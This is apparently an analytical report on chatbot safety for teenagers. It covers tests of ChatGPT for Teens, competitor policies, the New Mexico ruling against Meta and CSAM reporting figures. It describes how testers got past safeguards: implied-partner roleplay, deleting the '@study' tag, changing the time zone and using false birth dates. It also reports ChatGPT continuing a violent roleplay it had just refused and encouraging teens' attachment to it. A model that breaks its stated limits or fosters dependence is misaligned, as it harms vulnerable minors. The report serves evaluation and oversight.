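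These calculations don't show how closely the prompts resemble what teenagers write. Adults wrote the prompts and sent hundreds from a single account, across 13 conditions, which no real teenager would do. All the testing was also in English, on accounts in the San Francisco Bay Area, so it provides little evidence about whether a 15-year-old in Lebanon would be given a local crisis line number. The 74% is good evidence of a weakness on realistic-looking prompts in the United States, but not an estimate of how many American teenagers in crisis go without a referral.

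### Roleplay and friendship

ChatGPT's protections succeeded most clearly with sexual content. Whenever the institute's testers openly asked for romantic or sexual roleplay, ChatGPT refused, stated the limit and changed the subject. OpenAI deserves credit for this protection, but ChatGPT already responded this way before August, so the launch did not create it.

Less direct approaches sometimes worked. When testers wrote as if ChatGPT were already their partner, for example by asking whether it was cheating on them, it answered in that role. It was also inconsistent about violence. In one case it said it would not roleplay a person threatening to harm themselves, then continued the scene in its next sentence. This clearly broke OpenAI's rules, which prohibit first-person violent roleplay with teenagers even when it is non-graphic.

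ChatGPT followed the rule against acting like a friend less well. Before and after the launch, the testers ran 168 prompts about ordinary teenage life on accounts registered to a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old. Most replies were functionally the same in both periods, and several were nearly identical in wording. ChatGPT named a favourite colour and described things it liked doing with people. When a tester said that friends thought they talked to it too much, it accepted the concern and added, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

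Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, had said in August that the model should not "be the friend of a teen", according to NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026). Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina who did not take part in the research, told NPR that human-like language and interaction were "not OK for kids".

The institute's criticism goes too far when it objects to phrases such as "I'm glad you told me", which are ordinary politeness. A reply to a frightened teenager would sound cold without any. Its comparison between kinds of risk is more convincing. ChatGPT reliably suggested talking to a trusted adult when a tester described a danger from someone else, such as a stranger online or an aggressive brother, but rarely did so when the possible problem was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT itself. This comparison doesn't depend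 on the launch or on a change of model, and it concerns the situation that OpenAI's rule on emotional dependence was written for.

### Study Mode, breaks and advertising

To test the homework reminders, the institute's testers uploaded schoolwork and asked ChatGPT to complete it. With Study Mode off, the reminder appeared in 91% of runs, but ChatGPT then did the work in all 80 of them. Before the launch, it did the work about 80% of the time. The assignments came from only two sources, a set of problems on the Pythagorean theorem and a history writing task, so the result may not hold for every subject.

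Students can get around Study Mode in two ways. They can choose "Show me the answer" from a menu that ChatGPT often displays. This option appeared in 43% of replies to the 13-year-old's account and 90% of replies to the 17-year-old's. During Study Hours set by a parent, they can also delete the "@study" tag at the start of a message. They need to do this only once per conversation, and in the tests ChatGPT then completed every assignment.

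OpenAI confirmed to Fried that students are meant to be able to leave Study Mode, and said it had designed Study Hours to be flexible after consulting education experts and teenagers. The disagreement is therefore about what the feature should do. Flexibility can help a student who has understood a problem and only wants to check the answer. But a parent who sets study hours probably expects more than a tag the child can delete, and OpenAI could offer a locked version.

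Quiet Hours are stricter and do shut a teenager out, although testers could get back in by changing the device's time zone. In nearly 2,000 prompts, the testers saw only two reminders to take a break, each in a single conversation of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions of almost 400 prompts spread over several conversations. This is hard to reconcile with the 90-minute rule reported at the launch. The timer appears to restart with each new conversation.

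Free accounts registered to 13-year-olds showed no advertisements, as OpenAI had promised, though ChatGPT recommended products with photographs, prices and links. The promise appears in OpenAI's help articles, not in its legal documents, so OpenAI could withdraw it by editing a web page.

### The test of parental alerts

Before the launch, Jonas told Bonifacic that OpenAI aims to complete its human review and notify parents within an hour of the prompt. That would be a large improvement on November 2025, when Common Sense Media tested the alerts and found that they took from 24 to more than 48 hours and sometimes never arrived.

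To find out what triggers an alert, the institute created more than a dozen free accounts with no history and linked each one to a parent's account before any conversation. The testers played four invented teenagers aged 13 to 17. One was suicidal, one harmed herself, and two had eating disorders. Each conversation lasted a set time, from under five minutes to an hour, and included an explicit disclosure within the first few exchanges. No parent account received an alert, either within the hour or later.

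The longer crisis testing produced four alerts. Before the launch, testers sent 990 prompts over several weeks from one linked account registered to a 13-year-old. The psychiatrists had judged that 541 of these prompts warranted a crisis resource. The parent got two alerts, one three hours after the first crisis-level disclosure and the other three days after it. After the launch, testers used a different account to send 450 prompts, 251 of which warranted a crisis resource. The parent again got two alerts, both within an hour of testing on the relevant topic.

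OpenAI sent two alerts for 251 prompts. A parent needs to know that a child is in danger, but 251 separate messages wouldn't help. The lack of follow-up is a bigger problem than the small number of alerts, since OpenAI did not repeat either one while conversations on the same subjects continued. Another bigger problem is that neither alert gave the time of the conversation that triggered it, so a parent could not tell whether the danger was an hour or a day old. Ersoz (2026), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*, recommends more alert categories, along with summaries for parents that protect the teenager's privacy. These summaries could include the time without revealing the chat.

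The second alert after the launch, about disordered eating, arrived on 11 September. OpenAI had announced this type of alert on 18 August but did not switch it on until 10 September, and it did not tell parents about the delay.

### OpenAI's objection to the alert test

When OpenAI reviewed the draft, it told the institute that a parent's and a teenager's accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. It has since added this to a help page. In a public statement quoted by ABC News, OpenAI said "the bulk" of the testing may have started and finished before the parental controls were active, which would make the findings inaccurate.

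The institute checked its accounts and found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. Tom Siegel, its executive director, told NPR that several had passed the activation period "and still provided no notifications".

A few accounts that trigger no alert could be enough to show that the alerts are unreliable. Suppose that "several" means three. If OpenAI alerted parents in 90% of conversations as explicit as these, the chance of no alert on any of the three accounts would be 1 in 1,000. If it alerted them in only half, the chance would be 1 in 8. Getting no alerts from three accounts would therefore be strong evidence that the alert rate is below 90%, but only weak evidence that it is below 50%.

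However, this calculation works only if the conversations took place after the link became active. If a tester linked an account at noon, used it until one o'clock and left it linked for a week, the account would have been "linked for more than three hours", but the test would still have been invalid. The institute could answer the objection by publishing when each account was linked and when each conversation took place, and OpenAI could do so from its own logs.

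The institute's explanation for the missing alerts is less certain than its finding that they were missing. Only the long-running accounts produced alerts, so the institute infers that OpenAI's system responds more to weeks of accumulated history than to the severity of what a teenager says. But those accounts had also been linked for much longer, which, according to OpenAI, would be enough to explain the difference. They were also paid accounts, while the new ones were free. The three-hour delay of the first alert before the launch might also have occurred because the link had only just become active. The institute could distinguish between these explanations by linking a new account, waiting a day, and then making a single explicit disclosure.

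The objection is also awkward for OpenAI, because a parent who links accounts one evening may be most worried about that same night, when no alert can reach them. The institute says that AI mental-health apps made for teenagers phoned a parent within 15 minutes of the first similar disclosure. The comparison is not quite fair, since those apps have far fewer users and a narrower purpose, but it shows that a quick warning is technically possible.

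On this evidence, the alerts can work and sometimes arrive within OpenAI's hour. Nobody outside the company knows how often they fail.

### Accounts registered to 19-year-olds

To test age prediction, the institute's testers registered several accounts to 19-year-olds and then behaved like younger adolescents. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 conversations, during and after school hours, about middle-school homework, puberty, summer camps and needing a lift from their parents. Some said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but OpenAI never moved an account to the teenage version or asked for proof of age.

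OpenAI told Fried that it deliberately combines several signals instead of relying on a user's stated age, and that a prediction can take up to two weeks. The test ended sooner than that, so it cannot show that age prediction would have failed. The test also used about 140 prompts a day, which is unusual for a schoolchild and may have made the prediction less accurate.

The test does show that a 13-year-old with a false birth date can spend at least a week in the adult version. OpenAI has promised to use the teenage version when it is unsure of someone's age, and it has little basis for being sure about a new user who says they are 13. It told Axios that users get some added content protections while it decides, though weaker ones than in ChatGPT for Teens, but the testers saw no sign of them. Two weeks is also a long time in a crisis, and a parent would get no alerts during that time.

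OpenAI could apply the teenage version as soon as a user claims to be a teenager, and reverse it later if the other signals pointed to an adult. An adult might write "I'm 13" in a story or as a joke, and some would resent having to prove their age afterwards. But they would have a more cautious assistant for only a few days, a trade-off OpenAI said it would make.

### Two other tests

In *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls Parental Controls*, Zhu reports that the Family Online Safety Institute's November 2025 test found weak age assurance, slow enforcement of settings, exposure to risky content, and purchases inside the chat. According to Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts* (2026), the testers called the account protections "optional, easy to bypass, and inconsistent in blocking harmful content".

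A test of one simulated account can show that a weakness exists but not how common it is. As TechRepublic points out, the test also predates ChatGPT for Teens, so it cannot show how the current product performs. The test's criticism of slow enforcement remains the most relevant, since linking takes three hours and age prediction can take two weeks.

The peer-reviewed study *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) offers a check on the referral figures. It tested 25 popular chatbots (10 general-purpose assistants and 15 companions) in the first half of 2025. One researcher played a teenager in three situations adapted from medical teaching cases, involving suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use. Two paediatricians then rated the 75 conversations and resolved their disagreements by discussion.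 Unlike in the institute's assessment, the raters did not know which chatbot had produced each conversation.

The general-purpose assistants referred the teenager to a specific resource in 22 of 30 conversations, or 73%, and the companions did so in 5 of 45. The 73% is close to the institute's 74% partly by luck, because the margin of error with 30 conversations is about 16 points. Each assistant had only three conversations, which is too few to judge ChatGPT or any other product separately. Ryan Brewster, the lead author, cautioned in Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* that it is hard to generalize about the chatbots' quality because the team had not compared them with real clinicians.

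In the study by Brewster and colleagues, the general-purpose assistants recognised that the teenager needed more help in 27 of 30 conversations, but named somewhere to get it in 22. In the institute's test, ChatGPT similarly suggested a trusted adult far more often than it named a hotline, a professional or a medical resource. If both tests are right, these assistants usually recognise that a teenager needs help, and OpenAI's easiest improvement would be to make ChatGPT name a specific source of help.

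## How Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI treat young users

Among OpenAI's main competitors, Google and Meta let teenagers use a restricted version of their assistants, xAI lets them use its assistant with a parent's permission, and Anthropic does not allow them to use its assistant.

| Firm | Minimum age | How it checks age | What changes for a minor | What parents can see or control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
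| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | 13 | Stated age, age prediction, and a selfie or document on appeal | ChatGPT for Teens | Settings and alerts on linked accounts |
| Google (Gemini) | 13 with a personal account, younger through Family Link | Age on the Google account | Restricted Gemini | Whether a child under 13 has access |
| Meta (Meta AI) | 13 | Stated age and age prediction | No AI characters, limits on sensitive topics | Recent topics, and alerts about suicide risk |
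| Anthropic (Claude) | 18 | Stated age and signs in conversation | Loses the account if found | Nothing |
| xAI (Grok) | 13 with a parent's permission | Stated age | Optional Kids Mode | Kids Mode, if they turn it on |

OpenAI appears to be the only one of the five companies that publishes scores for how its models answer users under 18. Those scores revealed weaknesses, such as the poor results on eating disorders. The other companies' models may have the same weaknesses without anyone knowing, so comparing the companies only by their known failures would favor those that publish the least.

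### Google's supervised children and Anthropic's adults-only rule

Of the five companies, Google admits the youngest users, and it has the best information about their ages because a parent manages their accounts. This works for families who set up such an account. But a 12-year-old who opens a personal account with a false birth date avoids the parental step, and Google then has to guess the user's age, much as OpenAI does.

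Anthropic requires Claude users to be at least 18 rather than designing the assistant for teenagers. It says it does this because younger people are at greater risk of harm from conversations with chatbots. Anthropic looks for signs in conversations that a user is a minor, reviews accounts whose users say they are under 18, and closes those it confirms belong to minors. It has not published how many minors it finds or how long they use Claude before it finds them.

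The rule covers Anthropic's own app, but Anthropic lets other companies offer products for minors that run on Claude if they add safeguards. A 14-year-old may therefore use Claude legitimately through another company's homework app, and that company decides most of what a parent can see.

### Meta's internal rules and the changes that followed

In August 2025, Reuters revealed internal Meta rules that, according to a later KSL NewsRadio report, let its chatbots "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. The attorneys general of 44 jurisdictions then wrote to Meta and other AI companies. They objected that Meta had approved assistants that "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children" as young as eight, and said they would use all their authority to protect children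 from such products.

Unlike OpenAI's written rules, which prohibited the replies that Adam Raine's parents describe, Meta's rules permitted the conduct that caused the outcry. Enforcing Meta's rules better would not have helped, because a chatbot that flirted with a child could have been following them. Outsiders could not object earlier because Meta kept the rules private. This is a good reason to publish documents like OpenAI's Model Spec, although publication does not prove that a model follows them.

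Within weeks, Meta said its chatbots would stop discussing self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and romance with teenagers. The Decoder's *Meta updates its chatbots to block sensitive and romantic conversations with teens* (2025) reports that the chatbots would direct teenagers to professional support instead. A teenager loses little from a complete ban on romance, but a ban on discussing self-harm is riskier, since a teenager who has just confided in the assistant may take a change of subject as a rejection, even if it comes with a hotline number.

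In October 2025, Meta's *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025) announced controls over AI characters, which are chatbots with invented personalities. Parents would be able to block particular characters or turn off private chats with all of them. But Fortune (2025) pointed out that parents could not turn off Meta AI, the general-purpose assistant. Meta's reason was that the assistant offers teenagers useful information and educational opportunities, with age-appropriate protections on by default.

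Meta went further in January 2026 and paused teenagers' access to AI characters worldwide. Diallo (2026) reports in *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters* that the company was working on a version for teenagers that would keep to topics such as education, sport and hobbies. The pause protects more teenagers than the parental switch would have, because it also covers those whose parents never use the controls. It is also easy to check, since anyone with a teenage account can see whether the characters are available.

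### What Meta shows parents

Unlike OpenAI, Meta regularly informs parents about what their children discuss with its assistant. According to Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*, a parent who supervises a teenager on Instagram or Messenger can see up to ten topics from the past seven days. The parent cannot read the teenager's messages or Meta AI's replies, and the teenager can see the same list. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* that Meta extended parental supervision to the separate Meta AI app in October 2026.

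A list of topics is a reasonable compromise between a full transcript and no information. Parents can use it to start a conversation before there is an emergency, and it does not depend on software correctly judging that a teenager is in danger. According to Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026), the company also lists topics that its assistant declined to discuss, so parents can still see that their teenager raised them.

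The usefulness of Meta's list depends on how specific the topics are. If the label were "health", a parent could not distinguish a question about a sprained ankle from one about skipping meals. If it were more specific, a hostile parent could learn that a teenager had been asking about being gay. OpenAI's alerts create a similar danger for teenagers with abusive parents, but only after a reviewer has found a serious concern, whereas Meta's list also shows ordinary questions.

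In April 2026, Meta was still developing a system to alert parents when a teenager tried to discuss suicide or self-harm with Meta AI. It announced the alerts in July, according to ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026), more than nine months after OpenAI launched its own.

### New Mexico's order on chatbots

A New Mexico court has since made Meta's ban on romantic conversations with minors legally binding in that state. The state sued Meta in 2023, mainly over Instagram and Facebook. In March 2026 a jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties on Meta for misleading users about the platforms' risks. After a second trial, held without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance and ordered it to pay $567 million into a fund to reduce the harm.

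His ruling, the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), is dated 6 August, and only three of its 201 numbered paragraphs concern the chatbot order. He observed that Meta had argued at length that teenagers get around its safety tools, yet had expressed "exasperated surprise" that people did not use its chatbots as instructed. He considered it "reasonably expected" that teenagers and others would use chatbots in harmful ways.

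This reasoning is relevant to OpenAI's argument that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT. It does not bind a California court, and a public nuisance claim differs from a claim over one person's death. But a company that knows teenagers break its rules can hardly claim it did not foresee them breaking its chatbot's rules.

Biedscheid ordered Meta to "prohibit and prevent" romantic or sexualised interactions between its chatbots and users under 18 in New Mexico. Meta must also stop adults in the state from using the chatbots to simulate or discuss such interactions with a minor. Read literally, the word "discuss" could stop an adult survivor of child abuse from talking about what happened, or a parent from asking about signs of grooming. Meta will have to block the abusive uses without refusing these people.

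The judge did not say how to measure compliance with the chatbot order, though he was more exact elsewhere. For example, Meta must have a person review reports of child sexual exploitation within 48 hours and must limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram. If "prevent" means that no attempt may succeed, a single bad reply would put Meta in breach, and no current model is likely to meet that standard. It would be easier to enforce a maximum failure rate on an agreed set of prompts, including the indirect approaches that sometimes worked on ChatGPT.

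The order can protect only teenagers whom Meta recognises as teenagers. Biedscheid called age verification "the key" to making the platforms safe, but he concluded that the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act limited what he could order. The act restricts collecting personal information from children under 13 without a parent's consent. He therefore adopted measures Meta had proposed, though he called them "far from ideal or sufficient".

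Meta must check profiles, images, posts and comments on New Mexico accounts for signs that users have admitted to being a different age from the one they gave. A similar rule would be useful for ChatGPT conversations, because it would have triggered a check when testers with accounts registered to 19-year-olds said they were 13.

New Mexico had asked for an independent child safety monitor, but Biedscheid refused because the state had not clearly defined what the monitor would measure. Instead, Meta must write its own compliance report and file it with the court every June and December for five years. The state can challenge these reports in court.

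PBS reports that the measures cover only children in New Mexico, that Meta has no deadline for introducing them, and that the company planned to appeal. The five-year period stops running during an appeal if Meta posts a bond, a financial guarantee. Until the appeal ends, the order may matter more as a model for other courts than as protection for teenagers.

### The settlement with other states

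Meta settled with 51 attorneys general, from states, territories and the District of Columbia, on 26 August 2026. New Mexico was not among them. Meta will pay up to $17 billion over ten years, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, puts the total at about $18 billion, including a separate agreement for Texas. PPC Land reports that the court has since entered the settlement as a binding judgment.

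The main terms of Meta's settlement concern Facebook and Instagram as social networks. Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either one. California's summary also lists stronger age assurance and a ban on showing teenagers the number of likes, but it does not mention chatbots. According to *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026), New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, objected that the settlement leaves out child protections his state had already won at trial.

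The settlement provides stronger enforcement than New Mexico has. It requires Meta to bring in an independent auditor who has broad access to information, reports regularly and can take concerns to the attorneys general. New Mexico has no monitor, but it does have an explicit rule about chatbots. California's summary of the settlement lists no such rule. The settlement also bans Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features. That ban might apply to claims about Meta AI, since teenagers use the assistant inside Instagram, but it would not by itself require Meta to improve the assistant's behavior.

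Some terms become stricter if competitors accept similar ones; the daily limit, for example, would fall from two hours to one. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) therefore calls on TikTok and YouTube to join. Meta has a commercial interest in this, but there is also a safety reason, because a limit on one platform does little for a teenager who spends the saved hour on another. Restricting one AI assistant likewise does little for a teenager who switches to an unrestricted one.

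### Grok's age settings and its images of real people

xAI's rule on parental permission does little if the app does not enforce it. When Common Sense Media assessed Grok in January 2026, the app did not ask users to prove their age and did not seem to use clues from conversations to recognise teenagers. Grok had a Kids Mode with content filters, but a family had to know about it and turn it on. Even then, the testers got harmful replies. Kids Mode was an optional protection that failed for some of the families who did choose it.

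At the turn of the year, users of X, a social network with the same owner as Grok, asked the assistant to edit photographs of real people to show them in bikinis or undressed. Most of those pictured were women, but some were children. Ofcom and California's attorney general opened investigations. X first restricted Grok's image generation on the network to paying subscribers, and later said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

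Age settings could not have prevented this harm, because the child in a photograph may never have used Grok, and the person requesting the image may be an adult with a correctly verified age. Limiting the feature to subscribers made users easier to identify but left it available to anyone willing to pay. Only restricting what Grok would produce for any user could protect the child. A developer's responsibility for child safety therefore includes children who do not use its assistant.

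### Independent ratings

The Youth AI Safety Institute rates all five companies' assistants for young people. The table gives the month each rating appeared on the institute's list, except for the last row, which gives the month of publication.

| Product | Risk rating | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Under 13 | High | May 2026 |
| Gemini with Teen Protections | High | May 2026 |
| Meta AI | Unacceptable | May 2026 |
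| ChatGPT 5 | High | May and June 2026 |
| Claude | Moderate | June 2026 |
| Grok, including its account on X | Unacceptable | June 2026 |
| ChatGPT, with ChatGPT for Teens | Unacceptable | October 2026 |

These ratings do not form a reliable ranking. The lists do not give dates for individual tests, so some ratings may describe older versions. Meta AI's rating, for example, may predate the pause on AI characters. The October assessment of ChatGPT also used a larger test plan than the one behind the earlier "High" rating. Differences between the tests might therefore explain why Gemini received a safer-sounding rating ("High") than ChatGPT ("Unacceptable").

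In June, the Youth AI Safety Institute listed Claude's rating as "Moderate", the best of the group. Unlike the makers of the other products, Anthropic does not offer Claude to minors. The rating suggests that Claude is less dangerous for teenagers than some products that admit them, but it does not show how well Anthropic keeps minors out.

In a test from November 2025, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford held similar mental-health conversations with four assistants. They used teenage accounts for ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI, with parental controls or supervision turned on for ChatGPT and Gemini. They tested Claude without teenage protections because it had none. All four assistants responded better to explicit statements about suicide than to signs spread over several messages, and they did worse in long conversations.

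The assistants with protections for teenagers therefore had the same main weakness as the one without them. This is only weak evidence that the protections did not help, because the models also differed. The shared rating of "Unacceptable" also does not show which of the four would be least bad for a teenager. All four companies have since released newer models.

### Keep teenagers out, or build for them

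Excluding minors, as Anthropic does, spares families from having to trust protections that nobody has shown to work, and avoids encouraging teenagers to form a habit of using the assistant. Common Sense Media wants OpenAI to exclude minors for now too, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

The disadvantage is that minors who get in use the adult version, and no parent gets an alert. They also have a strong reason to hide their age, since a 15-year-old who mentions their age to Claude may lose the account. On ChatGPT, the same remark should only move them to the teenage version. If a distressed teenager hides their age, the assistant also lacks a fact that could help it respond well.

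Excluding minors also makes it more harmful to mistake an adult for one, because the adult may lose access to their work. Anthropic therefore has reason to require stronger evidence before it excludes a user, which lets more minors through.

Whether admitting or excluding teenagers protects more of them depends partly on how many get in despite being excluded. Suppose a million teenagers would use an assistant that admits them, and the company correctly gives 900,000 of them a teenage version. If 2% of teenagers on that version and 4% of those on the adult version get a seriously harmful reply in a year, that makes 18,000 plus 4,000, or 22,000 teenagers. If the company instead excludes teenagers and 100,000 still use the adult version, 4,000 of them get such a reply.

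Exclusion looks far better in the company's own records, but the other 900,000 may not stop using chatbots. If half of them switch to a competitor that is as risky as the adult version, another 18,000 get a harmful reply and the total is again 22,000. If more than half switch, exclusion leaves teenagers worse off overall. These numbers are invented, but in general the break-even share equals the risk of the teenage version divided by the risk of the competitor's product.

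The New Mexico judge worried about this kind of shift when he declined to impose strict age checks on Meta alone, predicting that they would push users to platforms outside the case. The argument is weaker when every major firm excludes minors, because teenagers then have fewer alternatives, or when the teenage version is barely safer than the adult one. If the two risks are equal, exclusion is never worse in this calculation, however many teenagers switch.

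OpenAI argues that teenagers need to learn to use AI. The calculation leaves out this benefit, but it applies mainly to schoolwork and information, while the most serious risks come from intimate conversations. Meta's pause on AI characters partly separates the benefit from those risks, because teenagers keep the assistant but lose the product most likely to act as a friend or partner. That seems a better starting point than giving teenagers every feature or none, though the assistant still has to respond well when a homework conversation turns personal.

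Anthropic could also reduce the harm to minors who get past its age rule without encouraging more to join. When a Claude user shows signs of being under 18, the company could switch them to more cautious settings while it reviews the account. If the user is in distress, it could give them a crisis referral before closing the account. Adults mistaken for minors would lose little during the review, so Anthropic could switch the settings on weaker evidence than it needs to close an account.

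## Preventing and reporting child sexual abuse material

Much of what developers do for teenagers is voluntary, but US law has long required them to report suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning sexual images or videos of children, when they become aware of it on their services. They must report it to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit, has run since 1998. NCMEC makes the reports available to police in the United States and abroad. In 2024 the REPORT Act extended the reporting duty to the online enticement of children and child sex trafficking.

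A company's duty to report begins only when it becomes aware of the material. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, more than 2,000 companies have registered to make reports, but only 78 had chosen by the end of 2025 to search their systems using NCMEC's list of known abuse images. A company that searches less finds less to report, so a low number of reports can result from either a safe product or careless monitoring.

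### What OpenAI says it does

OpenAI bans any use of its services to sexualise people under 18, whether or not AI made the material. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes protections at several points:

- Training data: OpenAI removes abuse material before training, so that models do not learn to produce it, and reports confirmed cases.
- Known material: it compares uploads with hashes, which are digital fingerprints of images that specialists have already identified. Some come from Thorn, a non-profit that builds child-protection technology.
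- New material: hashes cannot match an image that nobody has catalogued, so OpenAI also runs a Thorn classifier that estimates whether an unfamiliar file shows abuse.
- Conversations: other classifiers look for attempts to obtain sexual content about minors, including fiction and roleplay, and trained staff review what they flag.
- Enforcement: OpenAI bans the account and reports both uploads and requests to NCMEC. If there is evidence of continuing abuse, it investigates further and sends a supplementary report.

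If the user is on another company's app built on OpenAI's models, OpenAI notifies that company and lets it remove the user. OpenAI bans developers who do not fix a persistent problem. In a letter to US senators, OpenAI said it also checks image uploads against hashes from Take It Down, NCMEC's service for people who fear that a nude image of them as a minor is circulating. Some business customers can get an exemption from this filter if they meet strict requirements.

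A hash match is strong evidence, at least when the hash comes from NCMEC, whose analysts review each image at least three times before sharing its hash. A classifier's estimate is less certain, and OpenAI's post gives neither a detection rate nor a false-positive rate. A missed case may leave a child in danger, while a parent wrongly flagged for uploading a photograph of a toddler's rash could lose their account and have their name passed to the police. Human review should catch most false positives, but OpenAI does not say how many it catches.

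### The Safety by Design commitments

In April 2024, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic, Amazon and other companies adopted voluntary "Safety by Design" commitments with Thorn and All Tech Is Human, a non-profit concerned with responsible technology. The commitments cover the development, deployment and maintenance of generative AI.

Amazon reports its progress with figures, saying that in 2025 it scanned billions of publicly available items for possible CSAM and removed 1,098,047 of them before training its models. It also says it tests its models to reduce the risk of exploitative output, and that its own image models put an invisible watermark on every picture, which can help police tell a generated image from a photograph of a real victim. OpenAI cites its adoption of the commitments in its letter to the senators. In its 2025 post, it discusses many of the same subjects but does not report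 its progress on the commitments or say how much training data it removed.

Amazon's figures show why numbers are worth publishing even when they are embarrassing. The company reported 1,098,047 items to NCMEC, but found on review that only 4,376 were CSAM and retracted the other 99.6%.

### How many reports

OpenAI's counts for the first half of each year have risen steeply. The 2024 figures come from Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, the 2025 figures from OpenAI's half-yearly report, and the most recent from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page.

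| Period | Reports to NCMEC | Pieces of content |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 947 | 3,252 |
| January–June 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 |
| January–June 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 |

Of the 21.3 million reports NCMEC received in 2025, 1.5 million had some link to generative AI. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* gives 67,000 such reports for 2024 and 4,700 for 2023.

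The number of AI-linked reports rose 22-fold from 2024 to 2025, but almost 1.1 million of the 2025 reports were the false alarms that Amazon later retracted. Without them, about 400,000 remain. Amazon's AI division also filed 30,759 reports in 2024. If all of those were labeled as AI-linked, the number from everyone else rose from about 36,000 to about 400,000, or roughly 11-fold.

NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) sorts most of the remaining reports by how AI was involved:

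| Type of report, 2025, without Amazon's AI division | Number |
|---|---|
| Users altering or manipulating abuse files with AI tools, without a text prompt | More than 145,000 |
| AI link stated, but too little information to say what it was | More than 133,000 |
| Users uploading images and using text prompts to try to generate CSAM | More than 30,000 |
| Material found in training data | More than 12,000 |
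| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | More than 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as grooming by chat | More than 3,000 |

The second row shows how all such totals can mislead. The reporting form has a single box for generative AI, and companies tick it for very different reasons. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* (2026), the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn objected that this had misled the public for six months. Newspapers and senators had assumed that the large number of reports Amazon made in early 2025 were about AI-made images, but Amazon said that none were. She blamed Amazon for saying too little and NCMEC for the design of its form. NCMEC told her that it was working on a more detailed form, but that companies largely decide what they put in a report.

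### What a rise can mean

Suppose a service has 100 million users and one in 10,000 tries to obtain abuse material. If the company catches half of those 10,000 people and files one report on each, it files 5,000 reports. That total would double if the service had twice as many users, if the share of users who offended doubled, if the company caught every offender, or if it filed two reports on each person caught. Only the second change is a rise in offending per user, and the third is an improvement in detection.

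A company could distinguish these causes by publishing a few more figures:

| Possible cause of a rise | Figure that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| More users | Reports per million active users |
| Better detection | Detection rate on the same set of confirmed cases in each period |
| Duplicates and supplements | Number of distinct accounts and distinct files |
| More false alarms | Share of reports that a human reviewer confirmed |
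| More offending | Distinct confirmed offenders per million users, adjusted for the detection rate |

Between the first halves of 2024 and 2025, the number of reports OpenAI filed rose 79-fold, but the number of pieces of content rose only 23-fold, so the average report went from 3.4 pieces to one. This may be a sign that OpenAI began to file separately what it used to bundle together, but the typical case may have changed instead. The company also says that it can report the same user or file more than once and that its total includes supplementary reports.

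The 69% rise between 2025 and 2026 is equally hard to interpret. If the number of ChatGPT users had doubled in that time, reports per user would have fallen by about 16%. The 2025 figure also excludes Sora, the video app OpenAI launched that September, so part of the rise may come from Sora.

A change in the law can also increase the number of reports. Online platforms sent NCMEC 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, after the REPORT Act made such reports mandatory. NCMEC attributes the increase to the new requirement, not to a twelvefold increase in trafficking.

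Better evidence that AI-made abuse material is increasing comes from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material online and does not depend on companies' reports. It identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, compared with 13 the year before, and found more AI-generated images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Its figures also depend on how hard it searches, and they do not show which tools offenders used. Many offenders adapt freely available models to make this material, so the increase is weak evidence about ChatGPT's role.

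### Reports that police can use

A report helps a child only if the police can act on it. NCMEC calls a report a "referral" if it contains enough information for an investigation, usually details of the user, the imagery and a possible location. Reports are "informational" if they contain too little, or if many people have already reported the image. More than 10% of the industry's reports in 2025 did not show where the offence had occurred.

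In the most extreme case, the police could act on none of Amazon's reports, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). As with age prediction, a low error rate still produced mostly false alarms. If "billions" of scanned items means at least two billion, Amazon's system wrongly flagged fewer than 6 in every 10,000 harmless items. Amazon had deliberately set a low threshold for flagging. A low threshold is sensible for cleaning training data, since deleting a harmless picture does almost no harm, but it is a poor choice for sending reports that other people have to examine. Amazon now has people check these detections before it reports them.

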